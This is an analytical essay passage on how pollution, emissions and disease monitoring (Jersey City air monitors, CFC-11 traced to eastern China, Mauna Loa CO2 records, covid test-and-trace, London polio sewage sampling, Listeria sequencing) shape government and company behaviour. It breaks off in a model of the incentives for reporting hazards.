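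The Jersey City monitor's longer record is harder to dismiss. Mu and colleagues examined 21 occasions between 2007 and 2014 when the city warned residents of bad air. The monitor normally produced data on about 88% of days, but that share was around 28 percentage points lower on the day of a warning. To test whether this could be chance, they moved the warnings to random dates 5,000 times and measured the change in missing data around each set of dates. Few random sets produced a change as large as the real one.

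They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors and flagged about 159 (11.7%). With so many tests, chance alone would flag about 68, so a flag does not prove that a monitor's operator is gaming. But the flagged monitors clustered in certain places. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, where chance would produce about four. Monitors in counties that had failed a federal air standard were also more likely to be flagged.

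EPA officials offered a more innocent explanation. They said agencies take monitors offline for maintenance so that the monitors will be ready for a pollution episode. This could explain why readings often began to drop out before the day of the warning. It explains less well why Jersey City's monitor was still missing so much data on the day itself, or why the pattern was stronger in counties with more to lose. Whatever the motive, missing data from the most polluted days makes the official average too low.

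A regulator can remove the benefit of a missing reading by estimating it. Mu and colleagues tried estimating missing fine-particulate readings from other monitors within 20 miles. On days with real data, this method explained 81% of the variation, but it could fill only 39% of the gaps because many sites have no suitable neighbour. A model based partly on satellite data could fill them all. Its estimates suggest that, at the flagged monitors but not at others, the missing days included more very polluted ones than the recorded days did.

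A harsher approach is to assume the worst about missing readings, as the rule in Surat did for plants that sent few of them. The EPA can already substitute a site's highest readings for missing ones in some cases, but only if the site falls below the 75% threshold, so an agency that skips only its worst days can avoid this. The Surat trial is the main evidence that a stricter rule would improve reporting. Outside contractors could run the monitors instead, but Fisman and colleagues found that Chinese cities could apparently win over such contractors by giving them other work.

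The EPA also checks very little of the data it receives. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The Inspector General estimates that the local agency submits about 446,000 for fine particulates alone over the three years an audit covers, including nearly 3,000 codes explaining why a reading is missing. The EPA agreed to build a tool by 30 January 2026 that would compare the monitors' readings with other sources, such as satellites, and flag suspicious sites, though its staff would still have to ask the local agency why a monitor was off.

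## When do atmospheric measurements change what governments do?

Scientists can measure long-lived gases without the emitter's cooperation, because these gases drift to monitoring stations in other countries. Local pollution is easier to hide, since a local agency can switch off its own monitor when pollution is high. Governments have responded to measurements of long-lived gases at very different speeds. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, fell sharply within about a year of a published warning. The first binding international limits on greenhouse gases took effect fifty years after carbon dioxide measurements began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

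### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

The oceanographer Charles David Keeling began the record in 1958, about 3,400 metres up a volcano. The wind there brings air that has mixed over thousands of miles of ocean, so local pollution hardly affects the readings. Scientists had not known how much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel the oceans were absorbing. Within a few years, Keeling's readings showed that the gas was building up in the air. Its concentration rose from below 320 parts per million in 1958 to about 431 in April 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm*). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has kept a separate record there with its own instruments since 1974, so an instrument fault is a very unlikely explanation for the rise.

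Researchers needed fuel statistics and chemical analysis of the carbon to work out where the extra gas came from, and climate models to estimate how much it would warm the planet, because the record could not show either.

Scientists advising President Johnson used the readings in a 1965 report, but governments did not agree on a climate treaty until 1992, and it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries, starting in 2008, but the United States never ratified it. The EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and its first greenhouse gas standards for cars applied from the 2012 model year.

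In February 2026 the EPA repealed both the finding and the standards. National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) explains that the agency now thinks the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set such standards. This legal argument does not depend on the carbon dioxide concentration measured at Mauna Loa.

The long delay had many causes, including the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the temptation to leave that cost to other countries. But a global concentration is also a poor basis for holding anyone responsible. A country that cut its emissions by 200 million tonnes a year would lower the global concentration by less than 0.03 parts per million in the first year, while plant growth and decay make the readings at Mauna Loa swing by about 6 parts per million every year. Nobody could see such a cut in the record, or use the record to catch a government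 that falsely claimed to have made one.

If atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements had stayed flat over the long run, governments would probably not have negotiated climate treaties at all. But the measurements can't explain why some countries adopted strict policies and others didn't, because all countries had the same measurements.

### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 as a refrigerant and to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink.

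Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, inferred the increase from a slowdown in the decline of the gas's atmospheric concentration. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks down about 1.7% of the world's CFC-11 each year, so without new emissions the concentration would fall at that rate. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, which means that emissions were replacing about half of the loss. By 2015–2017 it was falling by only 0.4% a year, so emissions were replacing about three-quarters.

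Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model to estimate that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation could have made the increase look up to twice as large as it was, but couldn't explain all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce that. Faster leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause, since the share leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

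Air samples from Mauna Loa had already suggested that the CFC-11 emissions came from eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn samples that were high in CFC-11 also tended to be high in other industrial gases from that region. To narrow down the location, researchers turned to stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that CFC-11 readings there spiked when polluted air passed over, and that the spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia showed no such increase.

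The researchers used weather data to simulate the path of the air before each spike, then worked out which pattern of emissions best fitted the readings. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest remained unexplained, partly because many regions have no station close enough to detect their emissions.

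The air samples could show which provinces the emissions came from, but not which factories. In the summer of 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The group said that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed its use. China then inspected foam and chemical companies. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that the authorities closed some illegal production sites.

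Park and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* that by 2019 emissions from eastern China were below their level before the rise. In a companion paper, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions also fell, by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The table gives the estimates in tonnes a year.

| Stage | Worldwide | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
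| Before the rise | 54,000 (2002–2012) | 7,200 (2008–2012) |
| During the rise | 67,000 (2014–2016) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| After the fall (2019) | 52,000 | 5,000 |

### How much of the fall was due to detection?

Governments were already in a good position to act on the finding. Every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero, so new production anywhere was almost certainly a violation. CFC-11 also has no natural source that could confuse the readings. Foam makers could buy substitutes, though these cost more. The treaty's fund had approved about $150 million to help China close its CFC plants, which gave other governments a further reason to demand an explanation. They raised the matter at the treaty's regular meetings within months of the 2018 paper.

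Detection probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions in 2019. The excess emissions had lasted for about five years, and they disappeared soon after scientists, reporters and other governments drew attention to them. But Park and colleagues found that emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Some producers may therefore have cut back before the 2018 paper appeared, perhaps because China was already inspecting polluting factories more strictly. No comparable region escaped the attention, so it's impossible to separate the effect of detection from that of other causes.

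Detection accounts for at most a small part of the treaty's success. Global emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Even if detection caused the entire drop of 18,000 tonnes, that is about 6% of the total decline since the peak. Nearly all of the rest came earlier, as countries phased out production.

A treaty, a fund and a forum do not guarantee a response either. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. China and India reported measures that should have cut global emissions to about 2,400 tonnes in 2018. In 2020, Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated from atmospheric readings that emissions in 2018 were actually about 15,900 tonnes, a record. In 2021, China accepted a duty under the Montreal Protocol to destroy the gas, but global emissions in 2023 were only slightly lower than in 2018.

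### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no equivalent of the ban on CFC-11. Each country chooses its own emissions target and must submit a new one every five years. It must try to meet the target but is not legally required to succeed. Most of the agreement's binding duties concern reporting.

Since the end of 2024, countries have had to report every two years on their emissions and on progress towards their targets. Richer countries must also report the money and other help they give to poorer ones. The smallest and poorest states can choose when to report. Governments calculate most emissions figures instead of measuring them. For example, if power stations burn a million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country reports 2.4 million tonnes.

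A team of experts from other countries then reviews the report. They check whether the government followed the agreed methods and whether it left anything out, and they recommend improvements. They are not allowed to judge whether the target is ambitious enough. Other governments can question the country afterwards. The experts check calculations but take no measurements of their own, so they can easily miss a source that nobody knew about, such as the gas leaks that methane satellites find. Britain and Switzerland compare their figures with atmospheric measurements, though the agreement does not require it.

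A committee can contact a government that fails to report, but the Paris Agreement describes the committee's work as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The earlier Kyoto Protocol was stricter and required a country that exceeded its emissions limit to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty. A penalty has little effect if a country can avoid it by withdrawing, which helps explain why the Paris negotiators did not include one.

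There is little evidence that the reviews make countries more ambitious. The first reports were due in December 2024 and the next round of targets in February 2025, so the reviews came too late to influence governments that met the February deadline. Only 13 of 195 countries met it, and the others faced no penalty. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but cheaper solar power and batteries could explain much of the fall.

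In survey experiments that Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz published in 2022, Americans became more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement when they read that other countries had criticised the United States for falling short. The criticism had the most effect when the country had partly complied, and a government could weaken that effect by defending its record. This evidence is indirect, because more support in a survey is still far from a stronger national target. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

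### The American reporting programme

The United States could tell other governments a lot about its emissions because the EPA requires large emitters to report theirs. About 8,200 of them file annual figures under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and the EPA has used these figures to compile the national inventory (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*).

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting requirement for 46 categories of emitter. Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but report nothing until 2034, when the postponed methane charge is due to start. The EPA argued that the data serve no purpose that the Clean Air Act requires, and that ending the programme would save companies up to $2.4 billion.

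By November 2026 the EPA had not made the repeal final, so the programme still existed in law. *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EPA twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027. The EPA blamed the second delay on unfinished reporting software and the need to consider more than 50,000 comments. Two environmental groups sued over that delay on 22 October.

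Some opponents of the proposal had little interest in stricter climate policy. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, joined a Democrat in urging the EPA to withdraw it because it could harm investment in carbon capture and make American energy exports less competitive. Companies told the agency that they use the reporting programme to comply with foreign laws and show that their products have low emissions, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). Santarsiero's *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026), published by the campaigning news site DeSmog, reports that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the methane rules while saving the reporting system.

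At least nine states also draw on the federal rules in their own programmes. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities could become obsolete if the federal methods disappear. California avoided this risk by adopting fixed versions of the rules, and Colorado wrote its own reporting forms when the EPA's software was not ready.

The programme sets no limits on emissions, but ending it might raise them directly. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang estimated in 2021 that power plants covered by the programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%. They also found that companies with both covered and exempt plants shifted some emissions to the exempt ones, so the reported improvement was larger than the real one.

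### Proposed cuts to carbon dioxide monitoring

The Trump administration has also twice asked Congress to abolish NOAA's research office, which runs the agency's greenhouse gas measurements. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that the 2027 budget request would end funding for NOAA's worldwide network of monitoring stations, including Mauna Loa. The stated aims were to simplify management, bring research closer to daily operations and concentrate on public safety. NOAA's head, Neil Jacobs, told Congress that much of the agency's internal research would move to other offices and that the cuts would mainly affect outside researchers.

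Critics replied that public safety depends on research, and that nobody else could easily replace the network. Ralph Keeling, who took over the Mauna Loa record from his father, called NOAA's work "the backbone of the global effort to track greenhouse gases", according to Mongabay's *Trump’s budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025). His institution, Scripps, also measures carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and runs 14 stations elsewhere, so the original record would not necessarily end. But scientists would lose an independent check on that record and many of the sites that help them work out where the gas comes from.

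Congress refused the first request and seems likely to refuse the second. Freedman (2026) reported in *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* that Congress was set to give the research office $634 million for 2026, though the request was for nothing. For 2027, a House committee voted to keep the office with 2% less money, and a Senate draft released in November would also keep it. Gerard (2026) cautions in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* that the draft still needed the approval of both chambers and the president.

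Measurement programs can lose staff time and equipment even when Congress protects the budget. In April 2026, a pause in federal grants forced NOAA's greenhouse gas laboratory to send some staff home. By June, the administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors, according to *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation’s coastlines* (Hammerschlag, 2026).

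### How far do the data constrain policy?

The administration may want to stop these measurements because they limit what it can do, but cutting spending was probably part of the motive too. Freedman attributes the plan to abolish the research office to the office's work on climate change, although the same request would also have closed laboratories that improve storm forecasts.

The timing also suggests that the data constrained policy only weakly. The EPA repealed its main climate finding while Mauna Loa was recording its highest carbon dioxide concentrations ever and thousands of companies still had to report their emissions. Policy may influence measurement more than the reverse. An agency that no longer regulates greenhouse gases has less use for emissions data and can argue that collecting it is a waste of money.

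The reporting programme's strongest defenders in industry and Congress mostly valued it for carbon capture, exports or legal compliance. The Mauna Loa record also has support from people who disagree about climate policy. Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* recounts that the physicist William Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the planet, has said he wants the government to keep measuring it. Such support makes the measurements easier to protect, but people can accept every reading and still oppose cutting emissions.

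Stopping the measurements would harm future policy more than current policy, because nobody can go back and sample the air of a missing year. The NOAA laboratory that would lose its funding noticed the slowdown in CFC-11's decline. Without that laboratory, the Korean and Japanese stations could still have detected plumes from eastern China, but their data could not have shown that the problem was global.

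## When did disease testing change the course of an outbreak?

Testing for a disease slows an outbreak when people can and do act on the results in time to prevent further infections. England set aside £37 billion for covid testing and contact tracing, and the MPs who examined the spending found no clear effect on the epidemic. In 2022, a few months of sewage samples led the British government to offer polio vaccine to nearly a million children in London.

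Disease tests have three main uses. A person can use her result to decide whether to seek treatment or protect a partner. A health service can use it to ask her to isolate and to warn the people she has met. Officials can combine results from many people, or sample a city's sewage, to decide on policy. This third use, called surveillance, works even if nobody knows which people are infected.

### Learning an HIV result

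In 2004, the economist Rebecca Thornton studied how learning the result of an HIV test affected people in rural Malawi. Nurses offered free tests at home, and about nine in ten people accepted. They had to collect their results from a temporary centre some weeks later. Thornton gave them vouchers of random value, from nothing to about three dollars, which they could cash only if they collected their results. About a third of the people who got no money went to the centre, and even a small voucher roughly doubled that share. Because the voucher values were random, Thornton could separate the effect of knowing the result from the habits of people who were keen to know it.

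About two months later, interviewers gave participants a little money and offered to sell them cheap condoms. Sexually active people with HIV were three times as likely to buy some if they had learned their result, but on average they bought only about two more condoms, which would do little to slow an epidemic. Learning a negative result had no significant effect on purchases. Only about 6% of those tested had HIV, so the main finding comes from a small group, and Thornton measured purchases, not infections.

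A positive HIV test did more to protect other people once it led to treatment. In a 2011 trial of 1,763 couples in which one partner had HIV, starting drugs early cut transmission to the other partner by 96%.

### A model of testing and isolation

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Suppose testing finds a share *f* of cases, a share *s* of those people isolate, and a share *r* of their infectiousness is still to come when they do. Then

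new reproduction number = R × (1 − f × s × r)

The table starts from an R of 1.3 and assumes that testing finds half of all cases. The last column shows how many people would be infected in the tenth round of transmission, starting from 1,000 infections.

| Share who isolate (s) | Infectiousness still to come (r) | New R | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | – | 1.30 | 13,800 |
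| 80% | 0.6 | 0.99 | 890 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.14 | 3,800 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.09 | 2,400 |

The second and third rows have the same laboratory work, but the outbreak shrinks in one and nearly quadruples in the other. Slow results are similarly harmful, as the last row shows. The factors are multiplied together, like the chances of detection and punishment in Surat, so a weak one limits what the others can achieve.

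Testing stops an outbreak from growing only if f × s × r exceeds 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 0.23 when R is 1.3 and 0.67 when R is 3. If 40% of transmission happens before anyone gets a result, testing cannot stop growth at an R of 3, even if it finds every case and everyone isolates. Testing of this kind therefore works best alongside other measures that keep R fairly low.

The model assumes that isolation is complete, although people often infect those they live with, and that the cases found are as infectious as the ones missed. It omits contacts, who may isolate before they infect anybody, and people who take more risks after a negative result. It also treats *f* and *s* as independent, but a worker who would lose her wages by isolating may avoid the test, which lowers both.

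### A spreadsheet error in England

An accident in autumn 2020 created something close to an experiment on delayed contact tracing. Public Health England, the agency that collected test results, sent positive cases to the contact tracers in an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. When the files filled up, the remaining cases were left out. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 people got their positive results as usual, but the tracers did not know about them and could not warn their contacts.

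Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared 315 areas of England that had lost different shares of their cases. The losses did not appear to depend on an area's population or on how its epidemic had been developing. Infections and deaths then rose faster in the areas that had lost more cases. They estimate that the losses led to between 127,000 and 185,000 extra infections and between 1,500 and 2,000 extra deaths, but warn against taking these figures at face value. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) restate the finding in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, reporting that timely tracing of a case was associated with 63% fewer later infections than delayed tracing.

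Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, reached a very different conclusion by following individuals. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracers typically finished with a delayed case six days after the test, compared with three days for the others. The delay put the contacts' own contacts most at risk. Among those outside the household, 7.9% became cases in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. But most reported contacts lived together, and there was no such increase in infections within households. Across all contacts, there was no detectable difference in infections, hospital admissions or deaths.

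The two studies are hard to reconcile. Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate amounts to about eight extra infections for each delayed case. That is possible in principle, because infections compound. With an R of 1.3 and five days between one infection and the next, one extra infection becomes about 24 within six weeks. Each delayed case would then need to have caused only about a third of an extra infection at the start, or about 5,000 across all the delayed cases. But the higher infection rates that Findlater and colleagues found outside the household imply fewer than 100 extra recorded cases.

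Some of this gap must come from infections that nobody recorded. The tracers reached only about half of the contacts people named, and people do not name strangers on a bus. But to explain all of it, the missing infections would have to outnumber the recorded ones by more than fifty to one. Findlater and colleagues suggest that the area comparison captured effects other than the delay, since infections were already rising faster in some regions, and that it used slightly different dates from the error's actual dates. Several of them worked for the agency that replaced Public Health England, but their data track the affected people much more closely than the area comparison does. The delay probably caused extra infections, but probably far fewer than 125,000.

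Fast tracing could still be useful even if the effect was small, because the study compared longer delays with a delay of about three days, by which time many contacts had presumably begun to infect others. Findlater and colleagues found no clearer difference when they used only the quickest cases for comparison, but even those took up to three days.

The error also made official case counts too low. They showed about 4,900 new cases a day in the week before the discovery and 11,800 a day in the week after the backlog had cleared. People who saw the low figures may have been less careful, although Fetzer and Graeber's results held up when they allowed for this.

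### Testing a whole country

Slovakia tried to raise *f* as far as it could. After a pilot in four counties, it invited nearly everyone between 10 and 65, and older people who worked, to take a rapid test on the weekend of 31 October 2020. A week later, 45 counties with many infections repeated the testing. More than 80% of eligible people took part each time, partly because a negative test exempted them from lockdown rules. Anyone who tested positive had to quarantine with their whole household.

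Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia*, report that the share of positive tests fell by 58% in one week in 45 counties. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of testing from that of other restrictions. Slovakia had closed schools and restaurants in mid-October and issued a stay-at-home order a week before the national round of testing.

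The 58% figure also depends on who attended the second round of testing. Medo, Šuster and colleagues (2021), in *Technical comment on The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia*, point out that people who tested positive in the first round were told, along with their households, not to attend the second. The share of positives would therefore have fallen even if the testing had prevented no infections. Some people may also have skipped the second round because they suspected they were infected and could not afford for the whole household to miss work.

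Medo and colleagues instead used ordinary laboratory tests, which did not depend on who came to the mass testing. Between the week before the second round and the second week after it, recorded infections fell by 40% in counties that took part and by 22% in those that did not. If infections would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups, testing reduced them by about 23% (1 − 0.60/0.78). Another team adjusted for differences between the counties and estimated a reduction of 25% to 30%. Comparing counties in this way is fairer, but it covers only the second round. The government also chose the participating counties because they had more infections, so some of the extra fall could be a return to normal after an unusually bad week.

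The benefit did not last. One round of testing removes many infectious people from circulation at once, but R rises again when people leave quarantine and others become less careful. Pavelka and colleagues estimated that the epidemic was growing by 4.4% a day before the national round, which Medo and colleagues think is too high. At that rate, infections would return to their earlier level about a week after a 25% cut and about three weeks after a 58% cut. Hospital admissions began rising again in late November, and Slovakia went into a four-month lockdown in January.

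Černák (2026), in *Slovakia's Mass Testing*, goes further and argues that the campaign did not work, because R stayed around 1 for a long time afterwards. That is good evidence against a lasting effect, but it doesn't rule out a one-off fall in the number of infected people.

Pavelka and colleagues also simulated the testing in a typical county. Prevalence in the second round was 30% of its first-round level with household quarantine and 78% without it. The simulation probably exaggerates both reductions, because they assumed that the tests missed nobody. But the gap between them fits the simpler model above, in which finding cases achieves little unless infected people stay away from others.

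### Voluntary testing in Liverpool

Liverpool offered voluntary rapid tests to everyone without symptoms from 6 November 2020, at first with help from the army. By 2 January, a third of the city's 498,000 people had taken at least one test.

In *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022) compared Liverpool with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of neighbourhoods elsewhere in England. They chose the weights so that the mixture matched Liverpool on poverty, age and other characteristics, and on covid admissions in each of the seven weeks before any effect could appear. Hospital admissions are a better outcome than recorded cases here, because extra testing finds more cases even when it is reducing infections.

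In the first month, when the whole country was in lockdown, admissions were 43% lower than in the synthetic control. Over the full eight weeks they were 16% lower, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. But Liverpool had lighter restrictions in December than most of the comparison areas. After adjusting for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated a reduction of 25%, or about 240 fewer admissions.

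The first month's figure of 43% looks too large for isolation alone to explain. An earlier analysis found that the pilot raised the number of infections detected by about a fifth. In the model, raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.6 while 80% of people isolate cuts infections by an average of about 17% over the next five rounds, or roughly a month. That is close to the eight-week estimates but well below 43%. Zhang and colleagues note that heavy publicity accompanied the tests and may have made everyone more careful, including people who weren't tested.

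Fewer people came forward for testing in deprived neighbourhoods, where infections tended to be more common. Zhang and colleagues warn that testing will be less effective if isolating costs people money.

### What England's test and trace service achieved

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, criticised NHS Test and Trace in two reports. The first, *COVID-19: Test, track and trace (part 1)*, came out in March 2021. The BBC's *Covid-19: NHS Test and Trace 'no clear impact' despite £37bn budget* reports that ministers had justified the service as a way to avoid further lockdowns, but England had since had two. The £37 billion budget covered two years. A health service summary of the first report puts spending by then at £5.7 billion, with no clear evidence of the service's effect on infections. Research Professional News' *Public Accounts Committee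 demands “proper long-term strategy and legacy” for public health system* quotes the second report's conclusion that the service had "not achieved its main objective".

The committee's criticism is fair as a judgement on value for money, but two lockdowns do not prove that the service had no effect. Infections might have risen faster without it, though researchers have not settled how much faster. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a rapid review from 2025, rates the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. Twelve of its 13 studies were models, which assume much of what researchers want to find out. In one such model, from *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission and relies on population adherence*, good tracing could lower R by up to 15%, depending mostly on whether people report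 their contacts and follow the advice.

The evidence for the service's phone app is stronger. The app automatically alerted people who had spent time near someone who later tested positive. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, reports two estimates by Wymant and colleagues of the cases the app averted in the last three months of 2020: 284,000 from a model and 594,000 from a statistical comparison of areas. People who install such an app are probably more cautious than those who don't, which could inflate the second figure. Still, the app needed no phone call and could warn strangers whom the infected person could not have named.

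The system may have been weakest after the call. In September 2020, a report endorsed by the government's scientific advisers concluded that the service was having only a "marginal impact on transmission". Fetzer and Graeber write that the report attributed this to low engagement and probably poor adherence to isolation.

### Pay and isolation

Surveys suggest that a positive result makes people much more likely to isolate. Across 37 British surveys that Louise Smith and colleagues published in 2021, about 43% of people with covid symptoms said they had isolated fully. In an official English survey in February 2021, 86% of people who had tested positive said they had. The survey figures are close to the model's 40% and 80%, but they are probably too high because people tend to overstate how well they followed the rules.

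Smith and colleagues found lower adherence among people in financial hardship. England's legal minimum sick pay was then about £96 a week. From late September 2020 the government offered £500 to some low-paid workers who had to isolate, but many did not qualify.

The direct evidence that paying people helps them isolate is suggestive but not strong. In an Israeli survey early in the pandemic, 94% of adults said they would isolate if the state made up their lost wages, and fewer than 57% if it did not, but people do not always do what they say they will. A study of American states found fewer recorded infections where a 2020 federal law had given workers emergency sick leave they previously lacked, compared with states that already required it. However, the two groups of states differed in other ways, and such comparisons were especially unreliable in the first months of the pandemic. A trial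 that paid a random half of infected people to isolate would have cost little compared with the testing budget, and would have helped to show whether to spend the money on more tests or on wages.

### Poliovirus in London's sewage

Sewage testing can detect a virus without each infected person's cooperation. British laboratories routinely test sewage from the Beckton treatment works, which serves about four million people in north and east London. In most years they find small amounts of weakened poliovirus from someone who recently had the oral vaccine abroad, and no action is needed.

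In the first half of 2022, successive samples contained closely related viruses with new mutations, which suggested that the virus was spreading from person to person. The UK Health Security Agency announced this in June and started sampling smaller sewers to find out where it was spreading. By August it had found the virus in several boroughs. The government's vaccine advisers then recommended an extra dose for every child aged one to nine in London.

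The sewage samples clearly drove Britain's decision to run a campaign, because the country had no polio patients and would otherwise have had no reason for one. Waiting for a patient would also have taken a long time, since fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis. In New York State, an unvaccinated young man became paralysed that summer after catching a related virus. Officials then tested stored sewage and found that the virus had been there before he fell ill.

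London had several advantages. Doctors already had a safe vaccine and a list of children to invite. Britain had been free of polio for decades, so nobody had to argue about how much was acceptable. Officials could act without tracing the virus to a person, whereas a methane alert is of little use until someone has matched the plume to an operator. Vaccination also cost families very little, unlike ten days without pay.

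It is less clear how much illness the campaign prevented. Well under half of eligible children got the extra dose. Nobody in Britain developed paralysis, and detections had dwindled by the end of the year, but most Londoners already had some protection. The vaccine Britain uses is also much better at preventing paralysis than at stopping people from passing on the virus, so the outbreak may have faded for other reasons.

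It is harder to show that testing sewage for covid, which many governments began in 2020, changed decisions. Officials usually learn of a rise in the virus in sewage alongside patients' test results and hospital figures that show the same trend. They must then choose among responses that all have serious drawbacks, with no agreed level of virus at which to act. To find out what sewage testing adds, researchers could give the results to some health departments earlier than others and compare the departments' decisions.

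### Tracing food poisoning to a factory

Stopping an outbreak of food-borne illness requires finding the producer, but two people in different states who fall ill from the same ice cream have no obvious connection. Laboratories can find one by sequencing the bacteria from each patient. Bacteria collect small mutations as they multiply, so nearly identical genomes suggest a recent common source. If bacteria from a factory also match, the factory becomes a suspected source. Investigators still need to ask patients what they ate, since a supplier may have contaminated several factories.

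American agencies began sequencing all the *Listeria* they collected from patients, food and factories in September 2013. *Listeria* infection is rare but kills about one in five people who fall ill with it. According to Brendan Jackson and colleagues, investigators traced two outbreaks to a food in the year before sequencing began, five in the first year of sequencing and nine in the second. The agencies also improved their interviews and shared more data in these years, so sequencing may not explain the whole increase.

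In 2015, routine sampling in South Carolina found *Listeria* in products made by the ice cream company Blue Bell. Genetic comparisons linked the company's factories to ten patients who had fallen ill since 2010, three of whom had died. Blue Bell recalled all its products. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food and agreed to pay $19.35 million. Other producers could now expect that investigators might trace a hospital patient's illness to their factories, even from several states away.

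In 2016, Robert Scharff and colleagues estimated how much illness this sort of tracing prevents. They studied PulseNet, the American network of laboratories that compares bacteria from patients. States had joined at different times, so the researchers could compare them using data from 1994 to 2009. They concluded that the network prevented about 276,000 illnesses a year and saved around $500 million, while costing public agencies $7 million. They attributed most of this benefit to companies taking more care, since faster recalls prevented only about 20,000 illnesses.

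The estimate has serious weaknesses. PulseNet then used an older, less precise kind of genetic fingerprinting, so the figures do not measure the effect of genome sequencing. Because many producers sell nationwide, a state outside the network would also benefit if they became more careful. States that joined early may have been improving food safety in other ways. The study also multiplies the number of reported illnesses to allow for the many that go unreported, which magnifies any error.

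In a 2021 evaluation of sequencing, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found that each additional 1,000 genomes in the public database was associated with about six fewer illnesses a year for each type of bacterium studied. From this they estimated benefits of nearly $500 million a year by 2019, against costs of about $22 million. The agency was assessing its own programme, and because the database grew steadily while much else in the food industry changed, those other changes may explain some of the drop in illnesses. But sequencing could be worthwhile even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate.

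The needs of patients and of surveillance can also conflict. Doctors increasingly use rapid tests that identify bacteria without growing them. The patient gets an answer sooner, but the laboratory has nothing to sequence unless somebody also grows a culture, which the patient's doctor has little reason to order.

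## What happens when reporting a hazard harms the one who reports it?

Finding a hazard can harm whoever finds it. A government that reports a new virus may lose tourists, a farmer whose cows test positive may lose buyers, and an AI company that discloses an accident may be sued. These penalties deter testing and reporting, just as the penalty in the earlier inequality deters pollution. Paying people who report probably helps, but the best-supported remedy is sampling that doesn't depend on their consent.

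Suppose an infected farm would lose *H* by reporting, mainly through quarantine and lost sales, and would receive aid worth *A*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that somebody else discovers the infection. The farm then suffers the same losses, gets no aid and pays a fine *F* for concealment. A farmer who cares only about money will report if

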